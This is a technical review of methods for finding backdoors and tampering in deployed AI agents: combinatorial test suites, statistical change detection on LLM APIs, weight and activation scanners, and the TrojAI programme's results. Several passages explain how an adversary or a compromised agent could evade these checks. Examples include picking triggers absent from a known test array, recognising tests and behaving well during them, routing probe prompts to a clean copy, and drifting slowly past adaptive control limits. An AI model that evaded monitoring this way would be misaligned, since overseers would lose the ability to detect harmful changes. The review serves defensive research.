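The results depended heavily on the choice of factors. In early experiments without the map of similar images, Cody and colleagues found no correlation between coverage and error, because the loop and darkness factors hardly change when an image rotates. A field tester who leaves out the factor that matters could likewise get high coverage but learn little from it.

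The same paper responds to earlier researchers' criticisms that coverage does not correlate with errors on natural inputs and that it is weak against adversarial ones. The digit results are good evidence against the first criticism, at least for this task. Because nobody had tampered with the network or its images, the results do not address the second, which matters more for finding a backdoor.

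Work on aerial and satellite images is closer to the shipping example. Lanus and Freeman report that a model trained on pictures of aircraft in Southern California did worse in Northern California, while a model trained on northern pictures did no worse in the south. The northern images covered more of the pairs of conditions found in the south than the southern images covered of those found in the north. To find out which factors matter, they describe removing one combination of conditions from the training data, training a new model, and comparing its results on test images with and without that combination. For a set of satellite images of aircraft, resolution, type of landscape and hour of day affected both how many aircraft the model found and how many of its reports were correct. The season affected only how many it found, and the maximum viewing angle affected neither.

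Dropping viewing angle from the suite because of this result would save tests but could miss tampering. The experiment identifies factors that affect a clean model, but an adversary can train a backdoor to respond to a factor that normally makes no difference. Such a factor may suit the adversary better, because engineers have less reason to examine it.

*TestifAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) reduces the number of tests that must be run by predicting the results of complicated ones. The researchers altered the inputs of five models with changes such as blur, brightness and spelling mistakes, each at six levels of severity, counting no change as one level. Three kinds of change give 6³ = 216 combinations, of which 91 involve at most two changes. They ran those 91 and trained a second model on the results to predict the other 125. In experiments with three and four kinds of change, the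 predicted average over groups of tests was off by less than 7%, and the method needed 60–80% fewer runs of the tested model.

Testers can predict an agent's accuracy under three combined changes from tests with one or two, because a clean model usually reacts to them in similar ways. A backdoor that needs three conditions together can break that pattern. The tests with one or two conditions look normal, and so does the prediction, so testers still have to run the three-way tests. They could then compare the results with the predictions. If the predicted accuracy for a combination is 80% and the agent scores 5%, that combination deserves a closer look. Arif and colleagues measured robustness to ordinary changes and did not try the method on tampered models.

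The gap between testing for faults and testing for tampering is wider once an agent is in service. According to Lanus and Freeman, researchers have demonstrated combinatorial testing of AI mainly before deployment and have only proposed it for monitoring afterwards. NIST's *Combinatorial Testing for AI-Enabled Systems CT4AIES*, a joint project with Virginia Tech, is developing coverage measures and a tool for exploring data, and its aims include safety and security. *Tailorable Risk-Informed AI Test and Evaluation Strategy (TRAITES) Framework* (Lanus, Meno and Freeman, 2025) includes backdoor triggers and malicious model updates among the risks that should guide the choice of tests. None of this work gives a detection rate for compromised agents in the field, so the case for using covering arrays there rests on the mathematics and on the assumption that the tester has picked the right factors.

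### Simulated and live inputs

Testers can control simulated inputs completely. *Test and Evaluation Framework for Multi-Agent Systems of Autonomous Intelligent Agents* describes a ground facility that feeds simulated inputs to a satellite's sensors while the rest of the satellite is real. Once a satellite is in orbit, the ground station could insert a prepared image just after the camera. Testers could then combine any ship with any weather, and they would know the right answer in advance. But the test would bypass the lens and sensor, and an artificial image may differ from a real one in ways that affect the model.

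A live test avoids both problems. The operator could hire a ship, paint a marking on its deck and send it through the satellite's field of view. This is slow and expensive, and the operator can't control the weather, so live tests are best kept for a few important combinations, with simulation covering the rest. An intermediate option is to paste a ship into a real image from the same satellite, which preserves the sea and sensor noise but may leave visible edges.

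Ordinary traffic can also supply some of the tests. Many ships broadcast their position by radio, so the operator can often check whether the satellite should have seen one. The ground station could list the combinations these ships have covered since the last round and use simulated tests for the rest. Broadcasts can be false, so the operator should count only ships it has some reason to trust.

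A tester checking for tampering may need to run the full suite on every satellite. The 2021 framework treats two identical satellites as interchangeable until they learn something or suffer damage, so a test that only swaps them adds nothing. But the tester can't assume they are interchangeable if an adversary may have altered one of them. If ten satellites share a strength-6 array and each runs a tenth of it, they can find a backdoor that arrived in an update common to all ten. If the backdoor is in only one satellite and its trigger appears in a single test, there is a 90% chance that the test runs on a healthy one.

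### Test actions that cause no harm

A successful test may make a compromised agent do what the adversary wanted, so the tester has to make that action harmless beforehand. For the refund agent, the simplest way is to replace the payment tool with a copy that records each request and returns a normal reply without moving any money. The copy needs the same name, description and response times as the real tool, and it shouldn't carry a label such as "test mode", because the agent can read it. If the test requires the real tool, the tester can use company-owned accounts and a low spending limit enforced by the bank.

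Satellites need similar precautions because they share their findings. If one reports a simulated ship, a second satellite or a patrol boat could be sent to look for it. The ground station can hold back reports from tests if all reports pass through it. If satellites send reports directly to each other, a trusted component outside the model has to block the ones from tests, ideally after the model has produced its answer, so that the input carries no sign of a test.

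Tests can also change the agent. A satellite that learns from every image may learn from simulated ships too, and over many rounds its model of normal traffic will become less accurate. An agent with a memory may write a note about a fictional customer and later act on it. The operator should keep test inputs out of the training data. It should also copy any notes the agent wrote during a test before removing them, since a harmful instruction in memory may be evidence of tampering.

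### The load on a working system

Every test takes time and power from the agent's real job. Suppose the satellite needs half a second per image. The strength-3 array then takes 56 seconds, the strength-6 array about 93 minutes, and all 1,048,576 combinations about six days. If each image is one megabyte, the strength-3 array requires uploading 112 megabytes and the strength-6 array more than 11 gigabytes, so bandwidth may be a tighter limit than computing time. Generating the images on board would save bandwidth, but an adversary who controls the satellite could then read the generator.

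Language-model agents often take more work to test, because a task may take dozens of steps and the same input can lead to different actions. If a backdoor acts half the time when its trigger appears, running each test five times reduces the chance of missing it to 1 in 32, but it also turns 112 tests into 560 runs.

To limit the load, operators can run a strength-2 array often and a stronger one when the system is quiet, such as while the satellite is over land. The times should vary, because an adversary could program the backdoor to stay inactive during a regular maintenance hour. Pauses between tests also make them harder to detect, since a sudden run of 112 strange images is easy to distinguish from normal work.

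### Fresh and secret test items

An adversary who knows the test suite can design a trigger that it misses. Any four of the ten factors have 256 combinations of levels, and the 112-test array can include at most 112 of them, so at least 56% of all four-way combinations are missing. An adversary with a copy of the array can use one of these as the trigger and be sure that no test will activate the backdoor, while one without a copy has to guess which combinations are missing.

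The National Academies committee recommends isolating the model, test data and testing tools from one another's users and from operational networks as far as possible. It warns that an adversary can learn which manipulations might make the system fail in service just by reading the test data. One with write access could also remove the scenarios that would expose them. The list of factors deserves the same protection as the images, because an adversary who reads it can see what the tester has not thought of.

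A compromised agent can record every input it receives, so after each round the tester should assume that the adversary has seen the test items. The tester can easily make a new covering array from the old one by randomly reassigning the levels within each factor, for instance by swapping "tanker" and "fishing boat" throughout a column. The tester then makes new images for the new combinations. Every three-way combination still appears, but the four-way and six-way combinations are different.

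Fresh arrays also find more over time. Running the same 112 tests every week covers no new combinations, so it reveals nothing new about an agent that answers consistently. With newly shuffled arrays, each round has up to a 2.7% chance of including a given six-factor trigger, which adds up to a chance of as much as 95% after about 110 rounds. At one round a week, that would take just over two years, during which the backdoor could act many times.

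Even when the test items are new, an agent or attacker that can recognise tests can still behave well during them. The tester can make tests harder to recognise by drawing their backgrounds, writing styles and arrival times from ordinary traffic, and by avoiding anything that all the tests share, such as a file name or a sender's address.

The stored reference has no answers for new items, so the ground station needs another source of expected results. For simulated scenes, it can check the satellite's answers against what it put in the image. It can also compare the answers with those of a trusted copy of the model, within the measured tolerance. A small set of repeated items is still useful for direct comparison with earlier rounds, although reusing items creates statistical problems and risks exposing them. The tester should keep the results from repeated and new items separate, because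 a satellite that does well on the repeated items and badly on the new ones may have stored the earlier answers.

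## Telling from an agent's answers that its model has changed

A test suite can miss a backdoor if none of its inputs contains the trigger. A change test instead looks for side effects of planting the backdoor. An adversary usually plants one by retraining the model, which also changes weights the model uses for ordinary inputs. For example, a satellite retrained to overlook ships with a certain deck marking might report an unmarked cargo ship with 91.3% confidence, down from 91.8% before the retraining. Nobody would notice that difference in service, but a tester who measures it precisely enough can discover that the model has changed without finding the marking.

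Let P(y | x) be the probability that the reference version gives answer y to input x, and Q(y | x) the probability that the agent gives that answer now. The null hypothesis is that nothing has changed, so P and Q are equal for every x. The tester calculates a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true, and rejects the hypothesis if the p-value is below a limit such as 1%. A rejection is evidence of some change, which may be harmless. A p-value above the limit doesn't prove that the model is the same, since the tester tried only a few inputs and may have collected too few answers to detect a small shift. The test also can't detect a backdoor that was already in the reference version, because P and Q would still match.

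If a satellite's frozen model repeats its answers bit for bit, the operator can treat any difference as a change, without statistics. Change tests are more useful when answers vary from run to run, or when the operator can't check the weights, as with a company that rents the language model behind its refund agent. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions three incidents in 2025 in which users of the social network X got a version of the chatbot Grok with an altered system prompt. Grok's developer, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

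Most of the research concerns language models that companies serve over the internet, so the figures may not apply to a robot or a satellite controller. The methods differ in the access they require.

| Method | What the agent has to return | What else the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive samples | Its output for each input | The original weights, to design the inputs |
| Log-probability tracking | Probabilities of likely next tokens | Earlier responses to the same prompt |
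| Border inputs | The first token of each answer | Earlier answers, and control of the temperature |
| Rank-based uniformity test | Text | A working copy of the original model |
| Energy-distance fingerprints | Text | Earlier answers to the same prompts |
| Control charts | Text | A history of answers over time |

### Sensitive samples

The idea is older than today's language-model services. In 2019, Zecheng He, Tianwei Zhang and Ruby Lee published sensitive-sample fingerprinting, a way to check whether an image classifier running on someone else's computer has been changed. Let f(W, x) be the output of a model with weights W for input x. A small change ΔW moves the output by about (∂f/∂W)·ΔW, and for most inputs this derivative is small. The owner, who has the weights, therefore searches for inputs that make ‖∂f/∂W‖² as large as possible while still looking like natural images, and stores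 the unmodified model's outputs for them. If an adversary changes one weight by 0.005, an input with a derivative of 0.01 for that weight moves the output by only 0.00005, while an input with a derivative of 1 moves it by 0.005.

He and colleagues tried this on several kinds of tampering, including trojans, a form of backdoor, so their work is closer to the satellite problem than most later studies are. Designing the inputs requires the model's weights, so a customer of a closed model can't do it alone.

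### Log-probability tracking

Along with the text, some services return the log probabilities of the most likely candidates for each token. These are the natural logarithms of the probabilities, so a probability of 50% has a log probability of −0.69. Chauvin and colleagues use these numbers to tell whether a model has changed.

1. The tester sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token. The service returns that token with the log probabilities of its top candidates, usually between 5 and 20 of them.
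2. The tester collects ten responses from the reference version and ten from the current one, then averages each token's log probability within each group. If a response leaves out a token that appears elsewhere, the tester fills in the lowest value in that response.
3. The tester takes the absolute difference between the two averages for each token and averages these differences over all tokens. Call the result S.
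4. The tester mixes the 20 responses, splits them at random into two groups of ten, and recalculates S. After many such splits, the p-value is the share in which S was at least as large as in the real comparison.

Suppose only two tokens appear. If one token's average moves from −0.70 to −0.75 and the other's from −2.30 to −2.20, S is (0.05 + 0.10)/2 = 0.075. Whether 0.075 is large depends on the noise, which the tester estimates from the random splits. This estimate is valid only if the responses are interchangeable when nothing has changed. Ten responses from a quiet night and ten from a busy afternoon may not be interchangeable, because server load affects the rounding. The tester should therefore spread both groups over similar hours.

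To measure sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five small models by fine-tuning them (training them a little further), adding random noise to their weights, or deleting weights. They scored each method by its AUC, the probability that a comparison with an altered model gives a larger test statistic than a comparison of the original with itself. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. Log-probability tracking scored 0.915 overall, repeatedly asking 100 multiple-choice algebra questions scored 0.878, and comparing the text of longer answers scored 0.670. The uncertainty ranges of the first two overlap, but at the rates for GPT-4.1, log-probability tracking with one "x" an hour costs $0.14 a year, while hourly sampling with the algebra questions costs $332.

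The smallest fine-tuning change the method detected was a single training step on one conversation unrelated to the letter "x", with a learning rate (which sets how far each step moves the weights) of one millionth. It also detected the deletion of about 0.1% of a model's weights.

This result is encouraging because planting a backdoor normally takes many more than one fine-tuning step, but the experiment didn't test backdoor detection. The fine-tuning data was ordinary chat, and nobody was trying to hide the change. An adversary could train the model both to act on the trigger and to keep its old answers to everything else. There is already a sign that subtler changes can escape detection. LoRA, a common type of fine-tuning that trains small add-on matrices, was hard for every detection method to catch. Chauvin and colleagues explain that the same number of steps changes the weights much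 less overall with LoRA.

Access is another problem, because only 23% of the 710 endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a model) tried through the gateway OpenRouter returned log probabilities. A provider can also block the cheap version of the test by requiring longer outputs. In September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 output tokens from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own service.

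### Thirty-seven suspected changes in live services

Because the method costs little, Chauvin and colleagues could run it on real services. They sent "x" every hour to 189 endpoints from 10 providers for more than four months and collected over 1.7 million responses. Each hour, they compared one window of 24 responses with the next 24 and calculated S. They reported a suspected change if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its average over 100 recent values for that endpoint.

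They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints of 7 providers.

| Provider | Endpoints | Endpoint-years watched | Suspected changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 71 | 13.0 | 11 |
| Fireworks | 14 | 4.1 | 9 |
| Nebius | 36 | 8.2 | 7 |
| Lambda | 18 | 3.2 | 6 |
| Azure | 4 | 1.6 | 2 |
| Crusoe | 4 | 1.1 | 1 |
| xAI | 14 | 2.8 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 6.9 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | 8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |

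The 37 changes amount to 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The provider still decides which copy to run and how, so an endpoint serving one of these models can change even though customers might expect it to stay the same.

In June and July 2025, the researchers asked some of the providers whether the earlier suspected changes were real and what had caused them. None confirmed or denied any particular change. xAI and Fireworks did not answer. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

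Without confirmation, nobody can calculate a false alarm rate from these results. The strict limits make it unlikely that many of the 37 were noise, but some may have been trivial. On one Chutes endpoint, the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which Chauvin and colleagues attribute to a superficial change in the tokenizer. None of the results points to an attack. Recurring unexplained changes are still a problem for an operator looking for tampering, because each one could be a compromise and the provider may decline to explain it.

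The strict limits also made the field study much less sensitive than the laboratory tests. An S of 1.0 means that token probabilities shifted by a factor of about 2.7 on average. The single training step that the method detected in the laboratory would probably cause a much smaller shift. An operator who lowers the limit to catch smaller tampering will also flag more harmless changes.

### Border inputs

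If a service returns only text, the tester has to estimate probabilities by counting answers. Suppose a prompt makes the reference model answer "A" 50% of the time and "B" otherwise, and after tampering the share of "A" is 70%. If the tester knows the 50% exactly, the number of samples needed is about

n = [(z₁√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²,

where p₀ = 0.5 and p₁ = 0.7. For a two-sided false alarm rate of 1%, z₁ is 2.576, and for a 90% chance of detection, z₂ is 1.282. This gives (1.288 + 0.587)/0.2 = 9.38, and squaring it gives about 88 samples. The tester raises an alarm if the number of "A" answers is below 32 or above 56. If the 50% is itself an estimate from a limited number of answers, the tester needs about 176 samples from each version.

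A change is much easier to detect with a prompt for which two tokens are nearly tied. The move from 50% to 70% corresponds to a shift of 0.85 in the gap between the two tokens' raw scores. If the model had answered "A" 99% of the time, the same shift towards "B" would lower that share only to 97.7%, and the tester would need about 1,190 samples to detect it.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) calls these prompts border inputs and shows that a low temperature makes them even more sensitive. The model divides the score gap d by the temperature T before converting it to a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−d/T)). If tampering moves a tied prompt's gap from 0 to 0.02, the favoured token's probability rises from 50% to 50.5% at temperature 1, but to 88% at temperature 0.01.

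Their general result uses a signal-to-noise ratio that determines how well any test can do against a small change. With only two candidate tokens, it reduces to

SNR² = p(1 − p)·g²/T²,

where g is how fast the change moves the score gap. If the tokens are tied, p(1 − p) stays at 1/4 while T² shrinks, so the ratio grows without limit as the temperature approaches zero. If one token is ahead, p(1 − p) shrinks even faster than T² and the ratio falls to zero. A low temperature therefore makes an ordinary prompt useless for detecting small changes.

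Exact ties should almost never happen in theory, but rounding and variation between runs produce many near ties that behave like them. The tester finds these by sending many short random prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeping those that give more than one answer. Unlike the 2019 method, this doesn't require the model's weights. Chauvin and colleagues found between 105 and 1,182 of these border inputs among 20,000 prompts per model. Their standard test collects 50 reference answers to each of five border inputs and later compares them with three new answers to each.

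Three answers to one prompt would be far too few, because three draws from an even tie all agree a quarter of the time even if nothing has changed. The chance that this happens on all five prompts is only (1/4)⁵, or about one in 1,000, whereas a small change to the model often makes one token win every time. The method reached an AUC of 0.9 over nine models of up to 9 billion parameters, and hourly tests cost $2.20 a year. The next best method that uses only text reached 0.88 and cost $67. For a single step of fine-tuning, the AUC of border inputs was 0.87. That is good for such a tiny change, but an unchanged model would still produce a larger statistic than a changed one in about one comparison in eight, so an operator who needs few false alarms would have to collect more answers.

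Chauvin and colleagues tested 53 live endpoints once a day for 23 days and found 8 lasting changes. The public log of one provider, Together AI, confirmed one of them. The provider had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different, larger one. This is better evidence than the earlier field study obtained, though a complete swap of models is easy to detect.

The method doesn't work on every endpoint. At temperature zero, they found at least one border input on between 73% and 78% of 131 endpoints, depending on how many prompts they tried and whether they paid for extra reasoning tokens. Two endpoints hid the model's reasoning, so the tester could not see the first token. Harmless changes of chip or software also show up most clearly at near ties, so the tester needs to check whether maintenance work caused each alarm.

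### Comparing whole answers

Border inputs are short, unusual prompts, and an adversary who recognises them could route them to a clean copy of the model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses ordinary user questions instead. The tester needs a trusted copy of the original model and asks the service each question only once.

For each question, the tester generates 100 answers with the trusted copy and scores them along with the service's answer. Answers score higher when their tokens are less probable under the trusted copy. For each token in an answer, the copy ranks all possible tokens at that point from most to least probable, and the score is the average natural logarithm of the ranks of the answer's tokens. An answer whose three tokens rank 1st, 1st and 3rd scores (0 + 0 + 1.10)/3 = 0.37. The position r of the service's answer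 is the fraction of trusted answers it outscores, with ties broken at random, so an answer that scores higher than 37 of the 100 has r = 0.37.

If the service runs the same model, r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. After n questions, the tester sorts the positions from smallest to largest, r₁ to rₙ, and measures how unevenly they are spread with the Cramér–von Mises statistic,

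ω² = 1/(12n) + Σᵢ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ]².

A retrained model may use more words that the trusted copy finds unlikely, which pushes many positions towards 1 and makes ω² larger.

Zhu and colleagues used 100 questions and a nominal false alarm rate of 5%. They included two changes that an adversary might make. One was a hidden system prompt that told the model to ignore its safety rules. The other was fine-tuning on harmful questions and answers, which the test began to detect within the first pass over 500 training examples. For each change, they averaged the chance of detection as the share of answers from the altered model went from none to all. This average was between 0.86 and 0.90 for the hidden prompts. Both kinds of change affect many ordinary answers, whereas a backdoor with a rare trigger may affect hardly any.

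The test missed some subtle changes. When an 8-bit quantized copy replaced the original, the average detection rate for two of the three models was only 5%, the same as the false alarm rate. Comparing the text more literally can be worse. A rival method that compares answers character by character flagged one provider's Mistral model every time, because the provider left out the space at the beginning of each answer. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the detection rate dropped to 21%.

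A tester without a trusted copy can compare new answers with old ones. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, collect a fingerprint with 800 short requests spread over a fixed set of prompts. They turn each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. If X and X′ are random old answers to a prompt, and Y and Y′ are random new ones, the energy distance is

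2·E‖X − Y‖ − E‖X − X′‖ − E‖Y − Y′‖,

where E means the average. It compares the distance between old and new answers with the distances inside each group, and it is zero only if the two distributions are the same. Take the prompt whose share of "A" moves from 50% to 70%, and put "A" and "B" one unit apart. An old and a new answer differ 50% of the time, two old answers 50%, and two new ones 42%, so the energy distance is 1 − 0.5 − 0.42 = 0.08. The tester adds up the distances over all prompts and gets a p-value by random splitting, as in log-probability tracking.

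Leshin and colleagues tested five changes to a model they ran themselves. The next fingerprint detected four of them: a different model family, a newer version, different serving software, and 8-bit quantization. The fifth, a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6, took 18 fingerprints, or 14,400 requests, to detect. They report one alarm per change and none in the stable periods before and after, but they ran too few trials to estimate the false alarm rate well.

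Their live monitoring shows that alarms can have ordinary causes. In December 2025, it flagged a change at the provider Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. In November, nearly every fingerprint of the model Kimi K2 served by another provider, DeepInfra, triggered an alarm. An operator using that endpoint would have had little chance of noticing an attack. The system also adopts the newest fingerprint as its baseline after each alarm, so if the cause was tampering and nobody investigated, later tests would treat the tampered model as normal.

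### Agents that are supposed to change

If a satellite keeps learning, the null hypothesis that its model has not changed is false after every training round. The ground station can still test for changes between rounds, when the weights should stay the same. To monitor the agent across rounds, it needs a method that allows for some change.

Factories have long used control charts to detect changes in a process. The operator measures something repeatedly, calculates its mean μ and standard deviation σ over a reference period, and raises an alarm if a new value falls outside μ ± kσ, often with k = 3. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, apply this method to groups of language-model agents. They ask every agent the same questions at each time step, convert the answers to embeddings, and use the distances between the embeddings to reduce the group's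 state to one number. Because the chart tracks the group, an alarm does not identify the agent that caused it.

In one simulation, five agents asked one another questions and remembered the answers, some of which changed over time. Limits based on an early reference period produced repeated false alarms because the agents' ordinary learning gradually moved the group outside them. Adaptive limits, recalculated from the latest 200 steps, mostly avoided this.

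Then, starting at step 400, they made one agent answer with a fixed phrase increasingly often, up to 75% of the time. When this change took 10 steps, the chart gave a clear alarm. When it took 800 steps, the limits moved along with the group and the values mostly stayed inside them. The slow attack also did more lasting damage, because the other agents' accuracy declined and didn't recover.

Adaptive limits can miss a steady drift because the drift shifts the mean and widens the limits. Suppose the measured value rises by a constant amount δ per step, with no noise. The mean of the last w values is then about wδ/2 below the newest value, and their standard deviation is about wδ/√12. The newest value is therefore only about √3, or 1.7, standard deviations from the mean, however large δ is. Once a steady drift has filled the window, it can't alone cross limits set at two or three standard deviations,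 so the chart has to detect it near the start.

Helm and colleagues conjecture that every monitor faces this choice between flagging legitimate learning and missing an adversary who changes the agent slowly. Their experiments used agents with growing memories, not agents with altered weights, but slowly poisoning a satellite's training data would create the same problem. Comparing later answers with the launch results helps only for behaviour that learning should not change, such as reporting every tanker above a certain size.

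### When only some answers come from the altered model

The calculations so far assume that every answer comes from the altered model, but a service may spread requests over many servers, only some of which are affected. Chauvin and colleagues note in the border-input paper that in 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 and went undetected for weeks.

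An altered model is harder to detect when it handles only some of the requests. If the original model answers "A" 50% of the time and the altered model does so 70% of the time, sending 10% of requests to the altered model raises the overall share of "A" answers to just 52%. The tester then needs about 9,300 samples instead of 88, because the required number grows with the inverse square of the shift.

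Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, look for individual answers that don't fit the original model. The tester runs that model over each answer and calculates how much more surprising the answer's tokens are than expected under the model, in standard deviations. An honest provider's settings tend to shift all the scores together, so the tester first chooses one temperature that brings their sum as close to zero as possible. The tester then counts the answers that still score above 3 and raises an alarm if there are more than the original model produces under a range of legitimate settings.

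With 200 requests, API-TAIL wrongly flagged each of 26 honest endpoints at most 6.9% of the time. When a different model supplied 10% of the answers, it had at least a 69% chance of detecting this in 13 of 16 combinations of replacement model and request settings. When Mei and colleagues calibrated the rank-based test on the same range of legitimate settings, it detected none of the 10% replacements they tried. Mei and colleagues work for the company that developed API-TAIL, and they adapted the rival tests themselves, so an independent comparison would be valuable.

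Detection was least reliable for the replacement most similar to the original, the previous release of the same model. When that release supplied 10% of the answers, the chance of detection ranged from zero to 69%, depending on where the replacement ran and how long the answers were. A copy with a backdoor could resemble the original even more closely.

Altered answers may also be concentrated in a few sessions. Suppose one server in 20 runs a tampered model and each test session reaches only one server. Averaging 20 sessions makes the signal 20 times smaller, even though the session that reached the tampered server would have shown it clearly. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) therefore report the most extreme sessions separately from the average in *Ventor-QTest*. They also warn that text alone can't prove which component changed or whether the change was intentional.

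## Searching weights and activations for planted behaviour

Change tests miss any backdoor that is older than the reference, and a test suite may never include its trigger. Suppose the satellite passes both kinds of test, but the operator then learns that intruders once had access to the supplier of its original model. The tester has the model file and good reason to suspect it, but doesn't know the trigger. Backdoor scanners are meant for this situation, and search the model itself for either the trigger or traces left by planting the backdoor.

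The scan can run on the ground, so it takes no time or power from the satellite. The tester should first use hashes to confirm that the file on the ground matches the one in orbit. If the weights are frozen, repeating the same scan every month will mostly give the same result, so it makes more sense to rescan when a better scanner comes out. If the satellite's model keeps learning, each new checkpoint needs a scan. A company that rents a closed model has to rely on the developer's scans or on black-box change tests.

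### Reconstructing the trigger

Trigger inversion works backwards from a model to the input that activates its backdoor. For an image classifier f, the tester looks for a small patch that changes the model's answer on almost any image. Let Δ be the pattern on the patch and m a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The altered image is

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ,

so a pixel keeps its original value where m is 0 and takes the pattern's value where m is 1. For a chosen answer y, the tester searches for the m and Δ that minimise

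average over x of ℓ(f(x′), y) + λ·Σm.

The penalty ℓ is small when the model answers y, Σm measures the size of the patch, and λ sets how much size matters. Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019, repeats this search for every possible answer and compares the patches.

Suppose a model sorts images into tankers, cargo ships, fishing boats and empty sea. Making it label any image as a given type of ship takes a patch of about 900 pixels, but 40 pixels are enough to make it label any ship as empty sea. That difference is suspicious, and the 40-pixel pattern is the tester's first estimate of the deck marking.

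The search is practical for images because a computer can change each pixel slightly and follow the direction that lowers the total. This doesn't work directly on text, because there is no halfway point between two words. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, about 3.4 × 10²² five-token triggers are possible, so a scanner for language models needs a way to narrow down the candidates first.

### Classifying models by their weights

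A weight classifier checks a model for backdoors without any test inputs. To build one, the tester collects many models, some clean and some with known backdoors, calculates statistics for each layer's weights, and trains a simpler model on those statistics to tell the two groups apart. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US research programme TrojAI, describes several such statistics, including the largest and average weights, the singular values of each weight matrix (which measure how strongly it stretches inputs in different directions), and measures of how sharply the model's error rises when the weights change.

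Comparing two models weight by weight is hard because equivalent models may store the same numbers in a different order. Two neurons in the same layer can swap places, along with their connections, without changing any of the model's answers. Comparing averages or maximums avoids this problem because they don't depend on the order. One TrojAI method instead sorts the weights before comparing them.

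Detection is much easier if the suspect is a fine-tuned copy of a known clean model, because the tester can subtract the original and examine only what changed. This doesn't help if the tester's only earlier copy is the reference and the backdoor was already in it. The tester would then need a still earlier version, such as the public model the supplier started from.

According to Reese and colleagues, a backdoor's traces are easier to see in a model whose main task takes up most of its capacity. In a large model with a simple task, the traces can disappear among the many weights that the task hardly uses.

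### Reading activations

A third approach examines the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. The simplest tool is a linear probe. The tester records activations for two contrasting sets of prompts, subtracts the second set's average from the first's to get a direction v, and scores each new input by v·h, where h is the activations for that input. A high score means the activations resemble those from the first set more than those from the second.

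*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites an experiment in which such probes detected when a backdoored language model was about to misbehave, with an AUC above 0.99. They worked even with general pairs of prompts that contained no information about the trigger. However, researchers had backdoored these models themselves. A probe can also react only if the input contains the trigger, so it is more useful for checking live traffic than for deciding whether a model file contains a dormant backdoor.

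A sparse autoencoder gives a more detailed picture by splitting the activations into many features, only a few of which are active on any one input. *LLM Forensics* (2026) applies this method to models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. Some features separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly but did not always control the switch. Turning off certain other features suppressed it. A tester therefore can't assume that turning off a feature that reacts to the trigger will disable the backdoor.

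Sometimes the tester can guess what the adversary wants, such as for ships to go undetected or for refunds to go to a certain account. Qin, Hua and colleagues started from a known bad action and tried to find the situation that would trigger it, for example a prompt implying that the year is 2028. They looked for a change to the activations that made the model perform the action, then compared that change with the model's features to see what it meant. This worked for simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

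### TrojAI's 19,264 models

The largest comparison of these methods comes from TrojAI, a programme that IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, announced in 2019 and started in 2020. It covered the case where an organisation receives a finished model from someone else and can't inspect how it was trained. NIST and other evaluators built sets of models, about half of them with backdoors, and research teams wrote software to identify the backdoored ones.

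Each round had up to three sets of models. The teams received a training set with the right answers and submitted their detectors to NIST, which ran them on a hidden test set in isolated virtual machines without a network connection. A third set showed whether a team had tuned its detector too closely to the test set over repeated submissions. Later rounds had fewer training models, sometimes just one clean and one backdoored example, to test whether detectors could work with less information.

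| Type of model | Models built | Examples of triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 6,790 | A coloured shape, or a filter over the whole image |
| Object detection | 918 | A textured patch in the scene |
| Smaller language models | 6,882 | A word or short phrase |
| Large language models | 194 | A phrase that changes the content of the answer |
| Security software | 2,568 | Certain features of a file or of network traffic |
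| Reinforcement-learning agents | 1,912 | A pattern in the surroundings, or the movements of other objects |

The evaluators first scored detectors by cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. The penalty for giving a clean model a 99% probability of a backdoor is −ln 0.01, or 4.6 points, while the penalty for a probability of 60% is only 0.9. Teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities to avoid large penalties, so the programme switched to AUC, which depends only on how a detector ranks the models. An operator also needs a threshold for flagging models, though, and a high AUC doesn't show how many clean models that threshold would flag.

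Reese and colleagues judge trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as the models grew larger. Weight analysis was faster and worked best on small models when the teams had other models to compare them with, but it did much worse on large, complex ones. Neither method transferred easily. A detector that worked on images often failed on text, and adapting it took substantial work.

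Results also varied within a domain. While designing a round on models that recognise malicious Android apps, the evaluators tried existing detectors. The best, which classifies models by their gradients, had an AUC of 0.87 overall but only 0.62 for one way of choosing the trigger. An operator who saw only the overall figure would be too confident in the detector if the adversary had used that method.

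False alarms were a major problem throughout the programme. Some detectors flagged models that merely performed poorly. Others found what Reese and colleagues call natural trojans, which are shortcuts that a model learns without anyone planting them. For example, a model whose training images show cows only on grass may treat grass as evidence of a cow. An adversary could exploit such a shortcut, so the satellite's operator has reason to fix the model, even though the shortcut is not evidence of an attack.

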